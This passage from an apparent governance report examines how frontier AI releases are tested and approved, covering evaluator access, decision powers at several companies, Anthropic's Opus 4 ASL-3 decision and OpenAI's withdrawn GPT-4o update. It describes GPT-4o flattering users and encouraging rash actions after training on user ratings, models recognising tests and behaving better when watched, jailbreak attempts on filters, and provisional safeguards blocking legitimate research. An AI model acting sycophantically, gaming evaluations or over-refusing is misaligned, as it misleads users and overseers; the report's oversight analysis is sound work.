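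The European Union's Code of Practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. That is four weeks, which would fill the red-teaming slot in the worked schedule, and all the times stated for 2026 are much shorter. The longest recent window on miclchen's list was for GPT-5 in August 2025, when METR got its first checkpoint four weeks before release and worked for three weeks. The published figures may not be typical, because many companies give no duration. They can also overstate testing time, since an evaluator who gets access a week before launch doesn't necessarily have a week to test.

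Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix tests that break and run them again. With a short testing window, evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that isn't there, and a false report could delay a launch unnecessarily. The researchers concede that longer testing ties up company staff and could interfere with release schedules. They suggest agreeing on standard terms in advance and appointing one person to deal with the evaluators, so that less testing time is spent negotiating.

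### Bringing outside testers in earlier

Evaluators who start late in the release schedule get only the time that is left. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint also come too late for some dangers, because a company's own staff may have been using the model long before its release. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It has a stake in this proposal because it has been preparing to do this work itself.

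Companies have begun to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. In the worked schedule, an evaluator who already had a desk and an account could start on the week 8 checkpoint instead of waiting for a nearly finished model.

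Early access doesn't require anyone to wait for the findings. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board. If the report is reviewed externally, the reviewers receive it within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment. The external review can therefore end well after the executives have approved the plans it covers. Anthropic says it will try to schedule the external review before the board's.

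A fixed minimum wait would protect testing time more directly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using the checkpoint for anything but safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because having to pause at every checkpoint would give developers a reason to submit fewer. The rule would stop a late project from making up lost time by shortening testing, but it could not ensure that testers used the time well.

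### Signs that the gate has become a formality

A schedule can include every step in the worked example and still leave the gate with no influence on the launch. Most of the signs are visible in the plan itself, or in how it changes:

- The plan has a launch date but no date for the capability result, and no second launch date in case the model crosses the threshold.
- Training runs two weeks late, testing loses two weeks and the launch stays where it was.
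- Work on safeguards waits for a formal finding that most of the staff already expect.
- Red-teaming ends the day before the decision, with no time for repairs.
- Testers work on an early checkpoint, and nobody repeats the main tests on the model that ships.
- Sales staff promise customers a date before the result is due.
- An evaluator asks for more time, and the company launches without it. Apollo's missing assessment of Opus 4.6 is a mild case, since other evaluators did report.
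- The gate has never moved a launch. If each of ten releases had a 20% chance of needing more time, all ten would stay on schedule only about 11% of the time. A team that always starts its safeguards early could earn the same record honestly, so a reviewer should also look at when that work began.

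## Deciding who can stop a release

The example schedule left one week for a decision but didn't specify who makes it. Suppose that, shortly before that week, attackers find a way past the weapons filters. The safety lead wants four more weeks. The head of product wants to launch on Monday and have staff watch for abuse. Both have read the same test report, so more evidence won't settle the matter. The outcome depends on what power each holds.

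### Five powers that "sign-off" can mean

An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may reject. An approver must say yes before the launch can go ahead, and someone with a veto can stop it by saying no. The difference between approval and veto matters when the reviewer is too ill or overworked to respond, because a launch that needs approval has to wait, while one subject only to a veto can go ahead.

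Someone with the power to delay can hold a release for a fixed period, such as five working days to repeat a test, and then the power lapses. Someone who hears appeals can change another person's decision. An appeal is much more useful if the launch waits for it. After launch, a board can withdraw a model that runs on the company's servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

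A safety lead with a veto stops more dangerous releases than one who only advises, but also more harmless ones. Suppose a company plans 20 releases, two of them dangerous, and its safety lead objects to 80% of dangerous releases and 10% of harmless ones. With a veto, the lead stops an average of 1.6 dangerous releases and 1.8 harmless ones. If the lead only advises, and the chief executive accepts three quarters of the sound objections and one quarter of the mistaken ones, those averages fall to 1.2 and 0.45.

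The veto therefore stops 0.4 more dangerous releases but causes 1.35 more needless delays. It is the better choice if a dangerous release does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a needless delay. Releasing a model that helps someone build a biological weapon would easily do that much harm, but releasing a chatbot that is sometimes rude may not. Giving more people a veto also blocks more harmless releases. If five people each wrongly object to 5% of harmless releases, and do so independently, they will block 23% of them.

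### Who decides at five companies

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Nick Joseph told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually elect most of the company's directors.

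OpenAI's equivalent of the drafting experts is a standing committee called the Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's framework, the group reviews the evidence on each covered model and recommends whether to deploy it. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

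Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta describe their arrangements more briefly. Their entries below are based on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group SaferAI. The companies may have revised their frameworks since then.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Oversight | If safety and product staff disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
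| Anthropic | Internal experts and staff reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust hear afterwards, but must approve if comparisons with rivals' risks play a major role | The same two people decide, with no published rule for a split between them |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board committee can review; board can reverse | The chief executive or designated person decides, with or without the group's advice |
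| Google DeepMind | Outside experts, at the company's option | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", not named | No board risk committee described | No person or body named |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer, with loosely defined duties | Designated senior executives | Internal audit; no board risk committee described | The designated executives decide |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines, and outside experts where relevant | A leadership team | No board risk committee described | The leadership team decides, with no formal channel for challenge |

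Anthropic's officer appears to have real approval power, but the policy has no rule on who appoints or removes the officer. If the chief executive can do both, they can replace an officer who refuses approval.

The officer also holds several powers that another company might divide, including proposing changes to the policy, deciding what it means, checking major contracts against it and receiving reports of breaches. A single person who knows the policy well can settle questions quickly, but an officer who approves a doubtful launch may also be the one who decides that the policy allowed it. Anthropic partly guards against this by letting staff report a breach to another executive instead and by requiring that a report about the officer reach at least one board member. According to Anthropic's log of changes, in April 2026 it also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of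 a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

Despite its name, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, so a product team can't avoid the process by calling its model a minor update. The group can also ask for more tests, but it can't use those requests to hold a model indefinitely (or "filibuster", in the framework's wording), because OpenAI's leadership can decide without it.

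OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document published in May 2026, sets a firmer rule. The company does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. The document refers to the older framework for details of who makes the deployment decision, and the chief executive still decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has a separate duty to oversee these risks.

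These arrangements may soon change. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the 2025 text, OpenAI had anticipated updating the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached that threshold for cybersecurity, a finding it made under the existing framework. OpenAI could use the rewrite to settle whether a Critical model needs more than the chief executive's approval.

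### What a score of the documents can show

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. They marked down phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

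One criterion covers protocols for go/no-go decisions, or whether to develop or deploy a model. The companies scored higher on it than on any other criterion about decision-making. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 each scored 75%. Google DeepMind and three others scored at least 50%, while xAI and Cohere each scored 10%.

The scores for people who could resist a bad decision were much lower.

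| Criterion | Highest scores | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go protocol | 75%, six companies | Four at 50% or more, two at 10% |
| Executive risk officer | 75%, Anthropic | Three at 25%, eight at 0% |
| Ability to challenge management | 50%, OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA | Anthropic and Meta at 25%, seven at 10% or less |
| Board-level risk committee | 90%, OpenAI and Naver | Anthropic at 25%, nine at 10% or less |
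| Promise to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50%, four companies | Eight lower, most of them at 25% or less |

A release protocol can be clear without being independent. A company could earn a good mark by writing that its head of product approves every launch after reading the test results, because that names the decision-maker and the basis of the decision. This may explain why the study gives six companies 75% on go/no-go protocols but also finds it unclear who has the final decision or a veto on major steps such as a pause.

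The researchers acknowledge that they recorded whether a framework contains a process, not how good it is, and that they could not observe what companies do in practice. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. Conversely, a company with strong internal controls but a thin public document would score too low. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which received 90% for its management risk committee. That is a reason to read the published reasoning for the score, though it doesn't make the score wrong. Anthropic's scores are for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

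### Where to put the reviewer

A reviewer who works inside the product team usually knows the most about a launch. They will notice if an engineer has turned off a filter to fix a slow page, and can answer a question the same afternoon. NVIDIA's framework takes a similar approach, building risk work into the daily routine of engineers and product managers. But the reviewer's manager wants the launch to go ahead, and may also decide the reviewer's promotion. Reviewers in this position are well placed to advise and to handle small changes, but not to hold the only veto over a dangerous model.

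If the reviewer moves to a separate safety function, they no longer report to that manager. A central team also sees several products, so it can notice when one team is asking for something that another had to do without. But it answers more slowly and knows each product in less detail. It will also have to borrow researchers for the tests, and they may work for the people who want to launch.

A separate safety function's independence depends on who controls its appointments and budget. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decline to reappoint a member who objects too often. It can also move the staff who do the underlying work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.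 Outsiders can't settle the disagreement from the published framework, which describes the advisory group but doesn't guarantee the size of any team that supplies its evidence.

Board members can overrule a chief executive, which no employee can do. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk management committee. But directors meet only occasionally and mostly read what management sends them. If a committee meets every six weeks and a launch can't wait, the committee will either approve it by email with little discussion or learn about the launch afterward. A board is therefore better suited to hearing appeals than to giving routine approvals, as long as someone other than the chief executive can bring one.

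An outside body, such as a regulator or a licensed auditor, has the least to gain from a launch but also starts out knowing the least about the model. Joseph said in 2024 that he would feel more comfortable if outsiders made these judgements, but that there were no established auditors whom everyone trusted to make them. Anthropic now holds that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. No outside body has that power in any of the five arrangements above. California's law penalises breaking a published framework, but Stelling and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than the cost of nine hours of delay in the worked schedule, at $20 million a week.

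There are good reasons to leave the final decision with the chief executive, who can weigh risks that a weapons specialist doesn't see, such as the harm done by leaving customers on an older model with known flaws. The chief executive can also order repairs, while a reviewer with a veto can only block the release. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for both the decision and the resources for safeguards. Having one named person decide also prevents anyone from later blaming a committee.

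This argument assumes that the chief executive is good at telling sound objections from mistaken ones. In the example of 20 releases, the chief executive's advantage came entirely from accepting three quarters of the sound objections and only a quarter of the mistaken ones. Accepting half of each would stop 0.8 dangerous releases and 0.9 harmless ones, which is no better than tossing a coin over each objection. Pressure to launch makes this worse, because it gives the chief executive a reason to reject objections whether or not they are sound.

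A company can keep the chief executive's final say and make it harder to misuse. For example, it could let the safety lead hold any launch for five working days. If the two still disagree after that, the chief executive could launch only by sending written reasons, along with the safety lead's objection, to a board committee two days before the launch. Four full holds a year would cost at most $80 million at the worked schedule's rate. That is a lot of money, but a safety lead who used all four holds without finding a problem would have to explain them.

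Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule quite like this. OpenAI documents the advisory group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. Employees could therefore learn that leadership had overruled the group. But OpenAI's framework doesn't require leadership to notify the board committee before overruling the group, or to wait for the committee's view.

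### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had begun testing a version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests.

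Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he corrected himself, saying that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft thus confirmed the central claim, that the tests ran without prior review, but not Kokotajlo's account of what the board did next. Shaw also said that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

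A board can't reverse a decision it doesn't know about, and OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by chance. According to *The Optimist* (2025), a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned it.

The Deployment Safety Board apparently had no means of enforcing its rule. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and a search engine to put it in, so it could run the test without any action by the board. Important release checks need a mechanism that blocks a release until the rule is met.

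A technical lock can be fairly simple. The system that serves models to customers could block any version without a digital approval that matches its exact fingerprint, and two people from different departments could each hold part of the key needed for that approval. Companies already have some of these controls. For example, OpenAI uses multi-party approval and detailed logs to protect the weights of unreleased models. These controls exist mainly to prevent theft, but they could also stop an employee from starting a public test without approval. Engineers will need an emergency override for repairs, so the system should alert the safety lead whenever someone uses it.

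When a partner runs the model on its own machines, the developer may not control the system that loads it and has to rely more on the contract. The contract could prohibit any test on members of the public without written approval, give the developer access to the logs, and let the developer withhold later models after a breach. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its policy. That review is a good time to add such terms. A contract can't physically prevent a test, but it gives a second group of people, the partner's own lawyers, a reason to object.

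Both kinds of lock depend on what counts as a release. Staff may sincerely regard a small test as part of development, but on a service with 100 million users, a test on 0.1% of them reaches 100,000 people. The safest definition of a release is the first use by anyone outside the company who hasn't agreed to test an unreleased model.

### Whether staff would refuse

Asked about the worry that executives might ignore the rules, Joseph told 80,000 Hours that their employees wouldn't go along with it. If someone asked him to train a model in breach of the RSP, he would reply, "No, we said we would do that." If he gave the order himself, he said, his team would refuse. Breaking the policy would therefore take the agreement of the board, the leadership and the staff, and he couldn't imagine anyone getting it just because there was money to be made.

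His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied with the example of OpenAI. The company had long said its nonprofit board would keep it focused on its mission. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Wiblin concluded that power in a company isn't always exercised as the organisational chart suggests.

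The episode is an imperfect comparison, because the board had removed a chief executive rather than tried to block a particular model. It also gave staff little explanation, and many employees had a financial stake in the company. A board that published a failed safety test might have found more support. Even so, the case weakens Joseph's argument, because the employees, whom he treats as the final safeguard, defeated the body with formal authority. Joseph replied that Anthropic's Trust has direct authority to elect directors, but he agreed that a company ultimately needs a culture in which people think these things are important.

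Refusal also works better for some tasks than others. Training a frontier model takes many specialists who would be hard to replace, so a few refusals could stop it. Switching on a finished model may take only two engineers. If ten engineers could do the job and each independently had a 70% chance of refusing, there would be about an 85% chance that at least two would agree. People also can't refuse work they don't know about, and OpenAI's staff had no opportunity to refuse the test in India because Microsoft ran it.

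Employees who would refuse to break a safety rule may have nothing to refuse if the company changes the rule through its official process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board can approve it after consulting the Trust. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. An employee who had promised in 2024 never to break the policy could have kept that promise while working under the new version.

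## Making the release decision on incomplete evidence

Suppose the safety lead and the head of product disagree about launching a model on Monday and take the matter to the chief executive. The chief executive did not run the tests and has an hour to read a file that other people wrote about them before deciding. The evidence in the file may not be enough to show whether the model is dangerous.

### What goes into the file

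The file should cover the model's abilities, the tests of its safeguards, the risk that remains and any disagreement among staff.

In the example, testers could not show that the model falls below the threshold for helping novices make weapons. The model therefore needs filters that pass the test with 20 attackers and ten questions. The filters would pass only if no attacker got usable answers to more than one question. Nineteen attackers stayed within that limit, but the twentieth got four answers in 11 hours, so the filters failed.

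The head of product points out that the filters stopped 19 of the 20 attackers, or 95%. With so few attackers tested, the true share who would succeed could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25% (a 95% confidence interval). Anyone who succeeds can also post the method online, where people with no skill can copy it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The file should state concretely that a skilled person could get four answers in under two days' work, and that staff watching for abuse would probably notice a day later. The head of product's plan to launch and monitor would help catch the attacker, but it wouldn't take back the information.

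The file should include the safety lead's objection in the lead's own words, since a summary by someone who disagrees may soften it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a similar practice for its model Claude Opus 4, in which one team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and the decision-makers received both. Anthropic (2025) later published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, along with the internal critique and an outside review by METR.

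The chief executive should then ask whether the testers attacked the version that will ship, whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the results, which dangers nobody tested for, and what harm the company could undo after launch.

### Four possible outcomes

The chief executive can release the model, release it with limits, hold it or stop it. A hold lasts until the team meets a stated condition, such as passing a new test. A stop means the company abandons the release, withdraws a model that is already out, or pauses training.

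Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company released Opus 4, gave examples of how Anthropic could limit a model whose full safeguards weren't ready: block some responses, send questions on a subject to a less capable model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. These measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full safeguards. If none did, Anthropic would replace the model with one below the threshold. If it couldn't protect the model's weights, it would delete them. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to go that far.

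In the example, sending all biology questions to an older model would allow a launch on Monday. But an attacker might disguise a biology question as a programming task, and nobody has tested whether the system would catch that. So the chief executive delays the general release and lets vetted customers keep using the model, as the written requirement allows. As in the worked schedule, the repair and the new test take four weeks and cost $80 million.

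### Who has to prove what

Here the filters clearly failed their test. The decision is harder when tests neither show that a model is dangerous nor rule it out, because the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Inconclusive tests lead to a release if the safety lead has to prove that the model is dangerous, but to more safeguards or a hold if the product team has to prove that it is safe enough.

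Anthropic's 2025 policy required staff to justify keeping the weaker protections. They had to map the most likely routes to harm and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed to follow them. This included testing the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and estimating how much those abilities might improve before the next tests. If staff couldn't make this case, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

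This rule makes sense because one mistake is much worse than the other. If leaving out necessary filters would do 100 times as much harm as running unnecessary ones, the filters are worthwhile whenever the chance that they are needed is above about 1%. A test of a few dozen people can't show that the chance is lower than that. For a fault that is merely annoying and easy to reverse, the same rule would block many good releases for little benefit.

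Inconclusive results are common because most tests can either rule out a danger or show that it exists, but not both. Anthropic calls a test "rule-out" if a poor score shows that the model lacks a dangerous ability. These tests are relatively easy to run, but a good score doesn't prove danger, since the model may still fail at the harder parts of making a weapon. A "rule-in" test, which can show that the model is dangerous, is harder to pass and usually requires a trial with people, which takes much longer. A model can therefore score too well on a rule-out test to be cleared, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

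### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had begun preparing for this situation before it tested Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only the baseline protections, called ASL-2, but it had improved on some related tasks. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to put the stronger ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start learning from their use.

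The most direct test of Opus 4 was an "uplift" trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists at Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The card also reports results for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4 and which was a smaller step up from Sonnet 3.7.

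| Test | Lines set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable risk at 2.8× or less; significant added risk at 5× or more | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task | Danger ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Concern if the model matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |

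The results for Opus 4 were mixed. It scored above the upper threshold on one virology task, between the two thresholds on the other, and fell well short on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic considered the human grading of those questions unreliable. Deloitte's specialists found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Everyone in the uplift trial also made critical errors.

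In the uplift trial, Opus 4 scored within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out danger. That was sensible given such small groups. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans would have produced an uplift of 2.86 times, above the limit. The trial also had little chance of proving danger, because a perfect score would have been only four times the internet-only group's 25%, so no model could have reached 5×.

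The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic said publicly that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections and might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It had ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

Anthropic decided both cases by judgement, not by its written thresholds. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks, so those tests alone couldn't clear it. Anthropic relied on its expert testers and on the uplift trial of an earlier and probably less capable version of the model. Its judgement may have been right both times, but a team that wanted a different answer could have used the same discretion to reach it.

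Setting a safety margin in advance would leave less to discretion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the European Code of Practice calls for a margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail, and finds that developers often leave one out. Before the uplift trial, Anthropic could have specified that any result above 2× would count as inconclusive.

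### Nine months without an answer

In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, he wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after considerable work that included a well-funded randomised trial.

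Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The results of a trial in a real laboratory were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

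The decision may still have been right. A rule that requires proof of safety should sometimes lead a company to add safeguards to a model that turns out to be harmless. But a "provisional" safeguard can become permanent without anyone establishing that it is needed, while blocking some legitimate research. The uncertainty also made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act. Even when a company reasonably adds filters because it cannot rule out a danger, a competitor looking at the same evidence can reasonably ask for proof that the danger is real.

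Anthropic followed its rule in this case, when the safeguards were ready. If following it had meant holding back Opus 4 for months, the company would have been under much more pressure to read the results favourably, and this case doesn't show what it would have done.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on a different sort of incomplete evidence. The test results were good, but some of the company's testers had doubts. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

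OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

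Before launch, OpenAI put the update through automated tests, hands-on use by experts, safety checks and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style. But nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

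OpenAI had to choose between the quantitative results and the testers' impressions, and it launched because users had responded well. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Watched early use and feedback; by Sunday the problem was clear |
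| Late Sunday 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

By then the update had reached a very large audience. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The A/B test was poor evidence because a flattering model is likely to get good ratings. To see how much the testers' doubts should have counted, suppose that 10% of updates have a serious fault in behaviour, such as flattery. If faulty and sound updates are equally likely to please users, a good A/B result leaves that chance at 10%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones, their unease raises the chance of a fault to 31%. These figures are invented, but they show how experienced testers' doubts, even vague ones, can be better evidence of a fault than a precise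 measurement of user ratings.

A 31% chance of a fault would justify a few more days of testing, but not cancelling the update. The uneasy testers could have written 100 prompts in which a user was plainly wrong or about to do something rash, then compared the new model's answers with the old one's. That would have given other people evidence they could check, rather than only the testers' impression.

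Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had an entire section against sycophancy. But no launch test enforced it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception mainly to track progress.

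After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

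These changes moved some of the burden of proof from the doubters to the people who want to launch. It is still unclear how strong a doubt has to be to stop a launch. If any one tester's unease were enough, testers would block many sound updates. A short hold to investigate the doubt would be more practical than an automatic block.

OpenAI published this account within days of the withdrawal and was unusually frank about its mistake. But it did not say how many testers had doubts, how strongly they expressed them or who decided to go ahead, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision-makers received a clear warning or a passing remark.

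### Safety cases and Risk Reports

A company can write up its evidence as a safety case, which argues that the model meets a standard, or as a description of how much risk there is. Engineers in other industries already use safety cases to show that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting.

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted the standard's requirement to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its model as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon. It then assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a jailbreak that worked on most questions without making the answers much worse.

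As evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find, Anthropic described a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four answered all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that this challenge tested earlier filters. The filters protecting Opus 4 were smaller and were designed to block fewer legitimate requests, so they might be easier to get past.

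Anthropic still expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on up to 10 to 20 percent of days, or roughly 37 to 73 days a year. It listed the developments that would undermine its argument, such as evidence that attackers need less time with the model. If one of them materially weakened the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days.

Because the argument has steps, a critic can say exactly where it fails. Someone who believes a novice could get most of the necessary help in one afternoon would reject the assumption about weeks or months, and Anthropic concedes it is uncertain about this. The weakness of a safety case is that its writers set out to reach a particular conclusion. Ziosi and colleagues add that engineers developed the method for mature technologies with well-understood risks. A safety case can't rule out dangers nobody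 has thought of, so for a fast-changing technology it may create "a false sense of safety".

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's Risk Reports describe the risk that remains from each threat, give an overall assessment and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. A report doesn't have to conclude that the model is safe. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if it adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models. The company also has to review some past decisions in light of what it has learned since.

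Karnofsky argues that staff can be more honest in a Risk Report because an unwelcome finding no longer triggers an excessive, self-imposed penalty. This is an advantage, but it also makes the report a weaker check on release. Anthropic could report that a risk is high, argue that the benefits are higher, and release the model without breaking its policy. With a safety case, a company that fails to show that the model is safe enough has failed to meet the standard.

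An argument that a company has met its safety standard can overlap with a description of the remaining risk. Anthropic now calls its 2025 safeguards report a "proto-Risk Report" because it contained both. A release file needs both too, since the decision-maker has to know whether the team met its requirement and what dangers no requirement covers. For example, even an excellent safety case about weapons would not have kept the GPT-4o update from flattering people.

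Both documents are also less reliable if models can recognise tests, because a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for preventing sabotage by its models, but says it can't guarantee this for a technology that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The file should therefore record how often a model appeared to suspect a test, and good behaviour in those tests should count for less.

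### A decision record that someone else can check

The chief executive should write down the decision before anyone knows how it turns out. Otherwise a lucky release will look like a careful one, and people will remember their doubts as stronger or weaker than they were. The record below is for the invented launch. An auditor who was not present for the decision could use it to find the evidence, repeat the reasoning and check whether the company kept to its conditions.

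| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Hold general release; vetted customers keep access |
| Made by and when | Chief executive, by name, in week 19; planned launch was week 20 |
| Version | Digital fingerprints of the model and filters tested, both identical to those planned for launch |
| Requirement | No attacker gets usable answers to more than one of ten questions in 15 hours; set in week 5 and unchanged |
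| Burden of proof | On the product team, to show that the filters pass |
| Capability result | Testers could not show that the model is below the novice weapons threshold |
| Safeguard result | Failed: 19 attackers got one answer or none, and one got four in 11 hours; full log attached |
| Not tested | Attacks in languages other than English; sending biology questions to the older model |
| Signs that the model recognised a test | In 12 of 200 sampled exchanges; effect on the results unknown |
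| Residual risk if released now | A skilled attacker could get several answers before staff noticed, and could publish the method |
| Dissent | Head of product: one exceptional attacker does not justify an $80 million delay; full statement attached |
| Reply to dissent | Others could copy the method, and monitoring cannot recover answers |
| Options rejected | Release with monitoring, for the reason above; release with biology questions sent to the older model, because nobody has tested it |
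| Condition for release | Repaired filters pass a full new test with 20 attackers, including the one who succeeded |
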